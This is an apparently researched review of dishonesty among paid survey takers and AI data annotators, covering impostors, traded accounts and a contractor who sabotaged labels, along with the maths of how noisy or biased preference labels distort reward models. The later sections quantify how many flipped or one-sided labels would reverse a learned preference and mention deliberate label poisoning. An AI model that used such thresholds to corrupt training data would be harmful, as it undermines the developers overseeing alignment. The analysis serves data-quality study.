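| Forms that met the entry requirements | 1,928 |
| Flagged by checks on the form | 501 |
| Flagged during the phone call | 18 |
| Still eligible | 1,409 |
| Joined the study | 485 |
| Wrong social security numbers found afterwards | 3 of 202 checked |

About 300 of the 501 flagged forms were repeat applications, and another 156 had invalid addresses. The checks in the phone call added only 18 cases. The earlier checks may have already removed most of the dishonest applicants, or the warning about identity checks, which the researchers added to the form about two months in, may have deterred them. The remaining impostors may also have had good enough documents to pass. Kezbers and colleagues say they don't know how many deceptive applicants they missed or how many honest ones they turned away. They checked Social Security numbers only for participants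 who earned over $100, which left 283 people unchecked.

Eligibility was also easy to verify in this study, which was open to any adult in the United States with a suitable Android phone. A name and address nearly prove that someone is an adult in the United States, and the call checked the phone. But a name and address would not show that a person is a nurse or was brought up Catholic. Identity documents are good at stopping one person from entering ten times and at exposing a false name. To verify any other trait, the requester needs a document about that trait, such as a professional licence, and many traits that social scientists study have no such document.

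### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can also catch false claims by asking respondents about things that don't exist. In *Excluding Those Who Report Having "Syndomitis" or "Chekalism" Improves Health Survey Data*, Hays, Qureshi and colleagues added two invented illnesses to a list of real ones in a 2021 survey on Mechanical Turk. Of 6,832 respondents, 996 (15 per cent) said they had at least one of the two. For a second survey three months later, the researchers invited only people who had claimed neither. Of the 1,031 who completed it, 59 (6 per cent) now claimed an invented illness.

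The two surveys together give a rough idea of how many unreliable workers the question misses. Suppose a share f of workers are unreliable, and each claims an invented illness with probability q whenever a survey asks. The first survey then catches a share fq of all workers, and the second catches a share fq(1 − q) / (1 − fq) of those who passed and came back. Setting these equal to 14.6 and 5.7 per cent gives a q of about two-thirds and an f of about 22 per cent. This assumes that the people who came back were typical of those who had passed. Hays and colleagues put f at 25 per cent, which would be 1,708 people. That number also appears elsewhere as the count of people who claimed an invented illness, but only 996 did so in the first survey.

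The people who claimed an invented illness reported 15 health conditions on average, against 4 for everyone else. They also took longer over the survey, 27 minutes against 19, so a rule that removed the fastest respondents would have missed many of them. They tended to give the same answer to all four questions about sleep, even though two asked about sleeping well and two about sleeping badly. The question about the invented illness can't show whether they agreed with everything out of carelessness or calculated that sick people get invited to more health studies. That calculation would have been correct here, since people who reported back pain went on to a further survey.

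An impostor who claims only the trait that qualifies for the paid study would pass this test. So fake items work best inside a disguised screener, where they catch workers who tick every box to be sure of qualifying. Fake items also become less effective as workers learn to recognize them. Drug surveys have used an invented drug called "bindro" as a fake item, and Hays and colleagues found an entry in Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, warning readers not to select it.

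### Location, approval ratings and Masters status

Location checks look up the internet address a worker connects from. Kennedy and colleagues used a service called IP Hub, which reports the country and whether the address seems to belong to a virtual private server. This exposes only false claims about location, and only if the service recognises the server. A worker abroad who connects through an ordinary American home appears to be in the United States. Requesters can also look for several responses from the same address, but people in the same household or large organisation may share one, so Kezbers and colleagues advise caution in excluding workers on this basis. Their university did not allow them to store the addresses.

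A 2014 paper led by Peer found that Mechanical Turk workers with high approval ratings gave such good data that attention checks were unnecessary. By 2021, Peer and colleagues were calling the advice to rely on ratings "challenged, at best". In their first study, which used no filters, the median self-reported rating was 98 per cent on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, although the Prolific sample did far better on attention and honesty. A threshold of 95 per cent can't do much when most workers, good and bad, are above it. In their second study, workers with higher ratings gave slightly better data, but the data from the Mechanical Turk sample remained poor even with the threshold in place.

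Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, tested the threshold more directly. Participants rated 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the ratings should be negatively correlated. Most of the pairs were on Prolific and on Connect, CloudResearch's own recruitment site. On Mechanical Turk, over 96 per cent of the pairs were positively correlated. Individual participants can be scored in the same way:

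| Sample | Participants whose ratings of opposite statements rose and fell together |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no filters | 47.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, over 500 tasks and over 95% approval | 42.7% |
| Connect | 1.0% |
| Prolific | 0% |

The filter made little difference. Kay then removed people who answered too fast, gave the same answer many times in a row or failed attention checks, but that did not solve the problem either. One reason may be that careless workers had learned what such checks detect. For example, some alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree" to avoid a long run of identical answers without reading anything.

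Amazon charged requesters an extra 5 per cent to restrict a task to workers with the Masters qualification. In *Master Turkers*, Trenge and Griffith (2024) found that Masters gave worse data. They measured Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently a group answers related questions. The maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. On a ten-item self-esteem scale with half the items worded negatively, alpha was 0.76 for ordinary workers and 0.34 for Masters. On a scale with no reversed items, the figures were closer, at 0.82 and 0.73.

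However, Trenge and Griffith relied on workers to say whether they were Masters. About half the sample said yes, and 30 of those 155 people had used the site for less than six months. If many of them were lying or clicking at random, the low score belongs to people who claimed the qualification rather than to actual Masters. Restricting one copy of the survey to Masters would have avoided the problem. Two earlier studies by Rouse, which Trenge and Griffith summarise, found no advantage for Masters on a personality test or a test of cognitive ability. So the evidence that the qualification improved survey data is weak, although Anthropic's researchers thought it helped when they recruited annotators. In any case, a requester could not have learned from a good work record whether a worker was a veteran.

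### Vetted lists

CloudResearch began testing Mechanical Turk workers in 2020 and put those who passed on an approved list. By 2022, it had vetted more than 95,000 accounts and approved more than 60,000. In the main test, workers saw a word and chose which of four other words was most closely related to it. CloudResearch drew the questions at random from a large library, so workers couldn't easily share the answers. It also tested for bots and mischievous answers, and considered how often researchers had put a worker on their exclusion lists.

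In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues (2022) gave largely the same political questionnaires to three samples of workers, all with approval ratings of at least 95 per cent. CloudResearch had vetted the second and third samples but not the first.

| | June 2020, unvetted | July 2020, vetted | August 2021, vetted |
|---|---|---|---|
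| People recruited | 274 | 306 | 300 |
| Living outside the United States | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Correlation between positively and negatively worded items | 0.30 to 0.77 | −0.43 on average | −0.56 on average |
| Cronbach's alpha for a scale of left-wing authoritarianism | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Excluded by location and checks within the survey | not comparable | 14% | 7.3% |

In the unvetted sample, people tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. That produced strange findings, such as conservatives caring more about social justice than liberals did. The vetted samples showed the usual patterns. Removing people who failed attention checks and other tests within the survey then improved the results only slightly, so most of the benefit had come from the vetting.

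The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Rivera and colleagues ran the later surveys because the first had gone so badly, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad one anyway. Some of the authors worked for CloudResearch, though colleagues from outside the company analysed the data. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* compares approved and blocked workers, so a bad first sample is less of a concern. The blocked workers performed no better than chance on several measures. Approved workers were more accurate and more attentive, reported less cheating, and left the survey window less often when a question was easy to look up.

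This suggests that the vetting was good at finding people who could read English and were willing to do so, but far less effective against false claims about identity. In the comparison by Peer and colleagues, CloudResearch's vetted workers passed the attention checks more often than Prolific's, and scored 5.8 out of 7 for overall quality, against 4.6 for workers recruited directly on Mechanical Turk. Yet 55 per cent of the vetted workers falsely claimed to be in the right age range, compared with 60 per cent of the direct recruits. Samples of that size would quite often differ by five points by chance.

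### Were only 14 of 529 respondents valid?

In 2022, the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that only 14 of the 529 people they had recruited on Mechanical Turk for a mental-health questionnaire were valid respondents. That is 2.6 per cent, and they described the 14 as the only human beings in the sample. Many readers took the figure as a verdict on the whole site. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) replied that the researchers' own choices had produced unusually bad data, and set out how many people each step removed:

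| Reason for removal | People removed |
|---|---|
| Not eligible | 193 |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 |
| Did not complete the survey | 60 |
| Failed attention checks | 16 |
| Response time | 47 |
| Unusual answers to open-ended questions | 77 |

These numbers add up to 529, which would leave nobody. Probably 77 people reached the last step and 63 of them failed it, leaving the 14.

Cuskley and Sulik argue that the 193 ineligible people should not count as participants, because a worker who admits to being outside the target group and is turned away has done what the researcher wants. They also point out that failing the consent quiz isn't unique to Mechanical Turk. About 40 per cent of those who took it failed, and 25 to 45 per cent of people in laboratory studies misunderstand parts of a consent form. The failure rate on the attention checks was about 10 per cent, lower than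 in many laboratories.

Cuskley and Sulik also criticize the study's design. The survey took up to 50 minutes, when online surveys should ideally take 5 to 15, and it seems to have paid about $6. It asked for at least 20 sentences of free writing, and Webb and Tangney excluded people partly for repeating what others had written, though it is hardly suspicious for several people in their early twenties to expect to get married or buy a car. Webb and Tangney did not filter by location because their ethics board restricted the collection of identifying information. Cuskley and Sulik reply that software can check an IP address without storing it. They add that a pilot with 30 people on the site would have produced one valid respondent at most, and that Webb and Tangney should then have stopped before recruiting 529 people.

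The choice of denominator explains only part of the 2.6 per cent result, which is not an estimate of how many workers were human. Even among the 140 people who were eligible, passed the quiz and finished the survey, only 14 (10 per cent) were valid. Cuskley and Sulik cite research suggesting that about 60 per cent of unfiltered workers gave acceptable data. Low pay, boredom, strict marking and workers abroad could all have contributed to the gap, but nobody reran the survey with better settings to find out how much each mattered.

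Kay's experiment comes closest to such a test. The survey was short, had no essay questions, and paid $1.15, at an intended rate of $8 an hour. People on Prolific and Connect answered it sensibly for the same money, but close to half of the participants on Mechanical Turk contradicted themselves. So by 2024 Mechanical Turk had a serious problem that better survey design would not have removed, though it affected about half of the workers, not 97 per cent.

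Neither side of the dispute says much about impostors. No step in the table compared a worker's claims with an outside record, so even the 14 workers who passed could have lied about who they were.

### Which check detects which failure

Checks that prevent a false claim appear in the table alongside those that detect one, because for a requester the result is the same.

| Check | False identity | Low effort | Repeated entry |
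|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Only if the impostor is also careless | Partly | No |
| Opposite-worded questions | No | Yes | No |
| Disguised screener | Prevents some false claims | No | No |
| Two-step prescreen | Prevents most false claims, but misses consistent liars | No | No |
| Document about the trait | Yes, unless forged or borrowed | No | No |
| Photo ID, address and phone checks | Name and address only | No | Yes |
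| Question about something that doesn't exist | Only people who claim everything | Yes, until workers learn of it | No |
| Location check | False location only | No | Partly, through shared addresses |
| Approval threshold | No | Very little | No |
| Masters status | No | No clear benefit in surveys | No |
| Vetted list | Very little, apart from location | Yes | Not tested |

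## What dishonesty has been found among paid AI trainers?

Journalists have used leaked company files, undercover conversations and interviews to report on a trade in verified accounts, supposed experts who submitted gibberish, and a contractor who chose bad answers on purpose. These sources can show that dishonesty happens, but they don't provide a rate to compare with those from Mechanical Turk.

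### Spam in a programme for experts

Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to use specialists in the relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. In June 2025, Blum reported in *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with “spammy behavior”*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*, that internal documents showed unqualified contractors had submitted large amounts of poor work. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe extensive spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

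Former contractors told Blum that Scale often paid for nonsense because reviewers couldn't catch it all, and that some people came back after Scale had caught them. One said the company "just hired everybody who could breathe". A former manager who reviewed submissions said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager recalled that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and that they spammed all of the tasks.

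Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had safeguards to remove spam before any work reached customers. This only partly contradicts the contractors, who described the work submitted to Scale rather than the data it delivered. Scale could have paid for bad work and then discarded it. Neither side said how much of the data Google received was spam. The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and it can't be converted to a rate without the size of the workforce.

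It is also hard to tell how many of these people were impostors. Workers who never claimed to have a degree didn't lie just because Scale put them on an expert project. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a post on the website of the sociologist Antonio Casilli, accuses Scale of marketing its programmes as staffed by specialists while hiring in bulk without proper vetting, and of deliberately mismatching workers with tasks to justify low pay. The motive is harder to establish than the missing checks. But if the accusation is right, Scale made the false claim about expertise and deceived its client. A disguised screener would not help there, because the workers didn't make the claim.

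Some of Scale's countermeasures were crude. Landymore mentions memos that called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports, based on internal documents, that Scale had fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred users in some countries from projects to curb cheating. The bans show where managers thought the cheating came from, but they are weaker evidence than a count of who cheated.

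Business Insider also found that Scale had left many working files open to anyone with the link. Its reporters went through thousands of pages in 85 documents. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that some spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Other files named people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

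The number of names marked "cheating" is not a reliable count of dishonest annotators. The label records a vendor's verdict, and it could cover anything from sharing an account to pasting in a chatbot's answer. Scale sometimes got such decisions wrong, as the mistaken bans show, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Scale said it was investigating the leak and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

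### The trade in verified accounts

Outlier, one of Scale's platforms, asks new workers for an identity document, tax information and a phone number. Once an account has passed these checks, anyone with the password can use it to do paid tasks. The reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in such accounts. They describe what they found in *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems.

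Some people in these groups sell accounts outright. Others rent them out, letting someone else do the tasks and splitting the pay. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so European and North American accounts are worth more. A man in India offered the reporters access to an Indian account for $25, but few people wanted those.

The reporters first posed as a man living in Spain. In a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, they met someone with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in that man's name and said he obtained ten accounts a day this way. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document.

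The reporters then tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. They paid the seller the $70 he asked for, then another $30, and he ​asked for $50 more without handing anything over. The low price should have been a warning, because an account that really earned $35 an hour would recover $70 in two hours, and its owner would have little reason to sell it so cheaply. Some of the advertised accounts presumably don't exist, so counting advertisements would overstate how many accounts are traded.

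For the second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian account holder and offered 40 per cent of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six people in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50 per cent. On an account paying $35 an hour, those shares would be $14 and $17.50, and the owner would keep the rest. Another man showed images of work he said he had done on an Italian account. A third said he managed a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

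Most of these claims come from people with something to sell, so they may be exaggerated. The complaint about blocked accounts is more believable than the boasts because it makes a job seeker look worse. If true, it means Outlier was detecting some of the trade. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks, and the company didn't answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, and that Outlier monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them if necessary. Verification at sign-up can't show who does the tasks on a rented account.

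Account trading does not necessarily produce bad labels. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives a substitute a reason to be careful, and several of the Kenyans offered skills in mathematics or science. Many had probably learned the job legitimately, since Remotasks, another Scale platform, had a large operation in Kenya until it left in March 2024. A skilled mathematician in Nairobi may well judge two proofs better than the Italian whose name is on the account. The damage is clearer when the client wanted an Italian's opinion, for instance on which of two answers sounds more natural in Italian.

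### A contractor who chose the worst answer

The one admission of sabotage appears in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty about the work at first, and weren't sure their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

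Of the reported cases, this one bears most directly on preference labels, because the contractor was dishonest in choosing between answers. But it is a single anonymous account, and "sometimes" is too vague to give a rate. The contractor had little to gain by confessing to something that could get them fired, which makes the story more credible, but someone who dislikes the work might exaggerate their resistance to a sympathetic reporter. Cox's article is mainly about contractors dismissed for using AI on the job, and the three others it quotes were working on OpenAI projects. The saboteur had worked for several companies, so the admission shouldn't be read as evidence about OpenAI's data in particular.

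A contractor who answers some comparisons at random and deliberately picks the worse answer on the others is a worse annotator than someone who always answers at random. Suppose the contractor can always tell which answer is better and does each on half the comparisons. They would choose the better answer only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for someone who always answers at random.

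### Suspected infiltrators and a manager's relatives

Mercor said in a statement to Cox that its experts are "hired for their expertise and judgement". Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that the company had recruited 50,000 skilled people, including scientists, lawyers, bankers and programmers, and that it had twice failed to control who got in.

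Multiple sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of having worked for the company, using stolen credentials to get past its identity checks. This suspicion is second-hand and doesn't establish that any operative labelled data. Using a stolen identity is also a different problem from forging a diploma, because the person using it may be a competent programmer, just as the substitute behind a rented account may be a competent mathematician.

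In the other case, former staff told Forbes that the lead manager on Mercor's account with Anthropic had signed up his father and brother as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The scheme came to light because, on several projects, Mercor was paying contractors more than it billed Anthropic. Mercor said it had recovered the money and that customers lost nothing. Forbes' sources said Anthropic had not known about the incident.

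The fraud involved payments, so it is poor evidence about the quality of Anthropic's data. But it does show that an employee who can enrol people as experts can bypass whatever checks everyone else has to pass, a weakness that better tests of applicants would not remove.

### Which cases resemble Mechanical Turk?

| Conduct among AI trainers | Reported by | Nearest counterpart on Mechanical Turk |
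|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from supposed experts | Blum, Landymore | The nonsensical survey answers that researchers noticed in 2018 |
| Working without the degree a client asked for | Landymore | Claiming a trait to enter a paid study, if the worker claimed the degree |
| Marketing unvetted workers as specialists | *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* | None |
| Selling or renting verified accounts | AlgorithmWatch, Business Insider | Accounts that workers abroad may have bought from US residents |
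| Choosing at random | Cox | Careless survey answers |
| Choosing the worst answer on purpose | Cox | Respondents who gave false answers for fun, though only loosely |
| Enrolling relatives as experts | Forbes | None |

The two cases without a counterpart both depend on a middleman. A researcher on Mechanical Turk gave workers the screener directly and saw their answers. An AI developer that hires through a vendor learns about its annotators from the vendor. The vendor has reasons to describe them favourably, and its staff may have reasons of their own.

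Account trading has a closer parallel in ride-hailing and food delivery than on Mechanical Turk. Kennedy and colleagues suggested that some Mechanical Turk workers abroad had bought their accounts, but did not observe any sales. Ride-hailing and delivery accounts are traded openly. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes groups whose accounts let buyers get around background checks and driving-licence requirements. There too, a company checks one person and another does the job. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that couriers sometimes lend their accounts to friends for free, so that people who can't work legally have an income. The people supplying accounts therefore range from organised criminals to friends helping each other, and a shared account does not prove that a criminal network is involved.

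Survey trolls are only loosely comparable to dishonest annotators because their motives differ. The respondents who falsely reported artificial limbs or gang membership seem to have been joking or careless, and nothing suggests they wanted to harm the study. An annotator may object to the product they are helping to build, while few people feel that strongly about a survey topic such as kayaks.

Researchers have repeatedly caught Mechanical Turk workers falsely claiming a trait to enter a paid study. This is the best-documented lie on that platform but one of the least documented among AI trainers. Reports on AI trainers describe missing checks, unqualified people and borrowed accounts, but they don't trace a group of annotators from a false claim about their background to the labels they produced.

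### How many impostors would a call for specialists attract?

Nobody has measured the share of impostors among specialist annotators, but the formula used for Mechanical Turk shows how it would depend on recruitment. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement for cardiologists to compare medical answers. One per cent of them are cardiologists, and all 100 apply. Of the other 9,900, 3 per cent falsely claim to be cardiologists and apply too. These inputs and the variations in the table are illustrative.

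| Situation | Real specialists | Impostors | Impostor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor takes applicants at their word | 100 | 297 | 75% |
| A check stops nine in ten impostors | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| The same check, but every impostor gets three tries | 100 | 80 | 45% |
| No check, but 10 per cent of those who see the advertisement are specialists | 1,000 | 270 | 21% |
| The check with one try, and the better-aimed advertisement | 1,000 | 27 | 3% |

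If a check stops nine in ten impostors, almost a quarter of the people it lets through are still impostors. Getting that share below 5 per cent would take a check that stops about 98 per cent of them. Advertising where more readers are cardiologists, such as in a professional society's newsletter, reduces the share slightly more than the check does, and combining the two works far better than either alone.

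The row with three tries matters because some contractors came back after Scale had caught them. Its figure is based on each attempt having an independent one-in-ten chance of success, which is plausible if the quiz questions vary or the reviewer is tired. Searching a medical register for the applicant's name would give the same result every time, so trying again under that name would not help.

Three per cent is slightly below the lowest estimate of d from Mechanical Turk, which was 4 per cent for a survey of people over 35. The true value for cardiologists could be higher or lower. Specialist work pays far more than a survey, so the temptation to lie is stronger. But someone who falsely claims to be over 35 has nothing more to do, while someone who falsely claims to be a cardiologist may have to pass an interview or explain a choice of treatment. The seriousness of the lie would also deter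 many people.

If the vendor doesn't ask about qualifications, and cardiologists are no keener to apply than anyone else, d rises to 1 and 99 per cent of the people on the project won't be cardiologists. This can happen without anyone lying, but to the client it looks the same as a project full of impostors. The former manager at Scale described something close to this.

The formula counts people, but some people produce more labels than others. If a few people supply most of the labels, as they did for Anthropic in 2022, the result depends heavily on whether any of them are impostors.

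### What nobody has counted

A leak from a team fighting spam will naturally contain a lot of spam, and reporters tend to hear from contractors with a grievance, so both sources make the industry look worse than it is. Undetected dishonesty makes it look better, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Mercor has 50,000 recruits, and 10,000 or more contractors can work on a single OpenAI project, according to a document Cox obtained. These figures give an idea of the scale, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of dishonesty because nobody knows how many of those people misrepresented themselves.

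Much of the reported misconduct also concerns written work, where reviewers can easily recognise gibberish and can at least suspect that a chatbot wrote the text. They can't tell a careless preference label from a careful one by looking at it. The Scale documents may therefore cover the kind of spam that reviewers could see and miss similar behaviour in preference data. They can't be used to estimate how common that behaviour was.

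No published study seems to have applied the method of Wessling and colleagues to annotators, though a vendor could do so without much difficulty. It could pay its existing workers to fill in a survey about their languages, education and jobs, without making eligibility for any project depend on the answers. Months later it could advertise projects open only to people with certain backgrounds, and count the applicants who contradicted their earlier answers. For licensed professions it could also check the claims against public registers, which would catch people who had lied consistently. Vendors already hold much of this information, but one that found many impostors would have a commercial reason not to publish the result.

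Even this study would miss account trading, because the owner of a rented account can answer both surveys truthfully and leave the labelling to someone else, or give the substitute the earlier answers. To measure account trading, the vendor would have to find out who was using a random sample of accounts during the labelling.

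## What do dishonest labels do to a reward model?

The harm dishonest annotators do to a reward model depends on how they choose their labels as well as how many of them there are. If 10 per cent of the labels come from people who choose at random, the reward model will still learn which answers the other annotators prefer, though less clearly. But it can learn the reverse of those preferences if the same 10 per cent come from people who always choose the longer answer.

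### Random labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a low-effort annotator with a single number, the careful share η. This is the fraction of items to which the person gives real attention. On those items the annotator picks answer A with the same probability p as any careful person, and on the rest they toss a coin. The share of labels that go to A is then

ηp + (1 − η)/2

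If 80 per cent of careful people prefer A to B, and annotators label 70 per cent of items carefully and the rest at random, A gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3/2, or 71 per cent of the labels. The reward model should then score A above B by the log-odds of that share, ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.90, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives 71 per cent at that gap. If all the labels were careful, the gap would be about 1.39.

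A keeps the higher score at any η above zero. The formula minus one half equals η(p − 1/2), so carelessness shrinks a majority but can't reverse it. The developer can compensate by buying more labels. Close comparisons need about 1/η² times as many, which is twice as many at an η of 0.7 and four times as many at 0.5.

Random labels shrink large score gaps more than small ones. If 99 per cent of careful people prefer A, perhaps because B recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, the gap should be 4.6, but at an η of 0.7 it is only 1.7. For a 60 per cent majority, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.28. Random labels therefore make a terrible answer look only somewhat worse than a good one. They also weaken the last step of RLHF, because training changes the language model less when the scores shrink and the penalty for moving away from the starting version stays the same.

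### Reversed labels

If saboteurs reverse a share ε of all labels, the share for A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The first term is the proportion of people who prefer A and whose labels are unchanged, and the second is the proportion who prefer B and whose labels are flipped. Subtracting one half from their sum gives (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). The labels therefore reverse the order of A and B only when ε is above one half, and they contain no information when ε is exactly one half.

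One reversed label does as much harm as two random ones, because a coin toss gives the better answer half the time. An η of 0.7 has the same effect as an ε of 0.15. The contractor who told Cox about picking the worst response doubted that it made much difference, and the formula supports this view. Suppose such people supply 10 per cent of the labels and are wrong three-quarters of the time, as in the earlier example. If everyone else is careful, ε is 7.5 per cent. An 80 per cent majority then appears in the data as 75.5 per cent.

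Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same formula and check it with a simulation. When everyone prefers A but 20 per cent of the labels are for B, an ordinary reward model predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer A.

The threshold of one half applies to each kind of comparison separately. If 2,000 of a dataset's 100,000 labels are about drug doses, a few annotators who misunderstood their instructions could reverse 1,200 of those 2,000. That is 1.2 per cent of the dataset but 60 per cent of the labels on drug doses. Labels on related subjects might partly correct the mistake, since a reward model learns from all of them together. Researchers also study poisoning, in which someone submits false labels to steer a model towards a behaviour they want.

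### Labels that lean the same way

Hurried annotators may always choose the longer answer instead of guessing. Let p now be the share of honest people who prefer the longer answer, and b the share of labels from people who always choose it. The longer answer gets

(1 − b)p + b

If 45 per cent of honest annotators prefer the longer answer, and 10 per cent of all annotators (b) always pick the longer one, it gets 40.5 + 10, or 50.5 per cent of the labels. That puts it ahead of the shorter answer, which most honest annotators prefer. If the same 10 per cent had guessed at random, the longer answer would have got 40.5 + 5, or 45.5 per cent, and the shorter one would still be ahead.

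The order flips once b exceeds (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p). This threshold is 9 per cent in the example, 17 per cent if 40 per cent of honest people prefer the longer answer, and 29 per cent if 30 per cent do. A small group with a shared habit can therefore reverse the order only when honest people are closely divided. Such comparisons are probably common, since both answers often come from the same model.

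Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. If the true share of labels favouring the wrong answer is 50.5 per cent, a thousand labels would leave the direction in doubt, and a million would show a clear majority for the wrong answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about annotators whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. Independent swings around a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a lasting shift in one direction remains, even if the annotators never influence one another. They offer no experiments to show that stress has this effect, but the statistical point holds for any shared habit.

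Dishonest annotators' habits can cancel out when they differ. If 5 per cent of labels come from people who always choose the longer answer and 5 per cent from people who always choose the shorter one, the result is the same as 10 per cent random labels. Someone who always picks the answer on the left does no more harm than someone who picks at random, provided the software shuffles the sides. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias towards longer or shorter answers, because length is part of the answer.

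*Cheems*, a 2025 guide to building Chinese reward models, found that human annotators had no significant preference for one side of the screen. They tended slightly to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. An annotator who always chose the longer answer would disagree with these honest annotators mostly when one answer was much longer. A language model trained with the resulting reward model might then learn to write very long answers because they score well.

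Reward models may also exaggerate weak patterns in their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and reward models chose between answers that differed in one surface feature, and found that the models relied on some of these features more than people did.

### The men who chose pink phone cases

Impostors' answers are also biased in a particular direction, and the closest evidence comes from a study of phone cases by Wessling and colleagues. They analysed people's choices using a model from the same family as Bradley–Terry, which gives each product feature a value and uses those values to predict choices. The estimated value of a pink case was −0.53 for women and 1.85 for men posing as women.

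If offered a pink case and an otherwise identical one with a value of zero, 37 per cent of the women would choose pink, compared with 86 per cent of the impostors. Most people in a mixed sample would therefore choose pink once impostors made up more than about 26 per cent of it, which is near the low end of the impostor shares that Wessling and colleagues found. A company could easily have concluded from such a sample that women wanted pink cases.

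Some impostors tried to hide their ignorance. Some played a stereotype of the person they claimed to be, which is the most likely explanation for the pink cases. Others gave their own view, as they would have if they hadn't lied.

When comparing two answers about drug doses, someone who falsely claims to be a nurse might choose the more polished one to hide their ignorance, or the one with more medical vocabulary to sound like a nurse. If they gave their own view, they might choose the one that was easier to follow. Each habit rewards something other than a correct dose, and other impostors are likely to share it, so the coin-toss formula would describe their labels poorly.

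It is unclear how far this applies to preference labels. Most people know the stereotype about women and pink, but few have a comparable idea of how a tax lawyer would judge two summaries of a contract. Someone posing as a tax lawyer may therefore have no stereotype to imitate. If one summary is obviously bad, the impostor's own view may also match a real lawyer's.

### Experiments with wrong labels

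*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy labels in preference data at 20 to 40 per cent, based on earlier work. A label counted as noisy if it disagreed with a reference such as an expert's choice. The figure therefore includes honest differences of opinion, and many of the labels behind it came from AI systems, so it doesn't measure how often annotators are dishonest.

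Honest annotators can hold their preferences quite weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. On some trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected on 9 per cent of those trials.

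To measure how wrong labels affect training, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's choices as correct and then corrupted some of them. They used these labels to train a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. The model summarised Reddit posts in one task and replied in conversations in the other. Gao and colleagues measured how often its output beat the output of the same model before DPO.

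When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 per cent of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50 per cent.

Gao and colleagues tested three types of label noise: random flips, mistakes that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in the underlying scores. They concluded that the amount of noise matters but the type does not. None of the three types systematically favoured one kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to annotators who share a habit of doing so.

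Wu tested two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, trained on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with the winner and loser swapped in some of them. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy when Wu swapped 10 per cent of the labels, 2.5 points at 20 per cent and 4.5 points at 30 per cent. The average gap between the winner's score and the loser's shrank much faster. It halved at 16 per cent swaps for the smaller model and at 33 per cent for the larger one.

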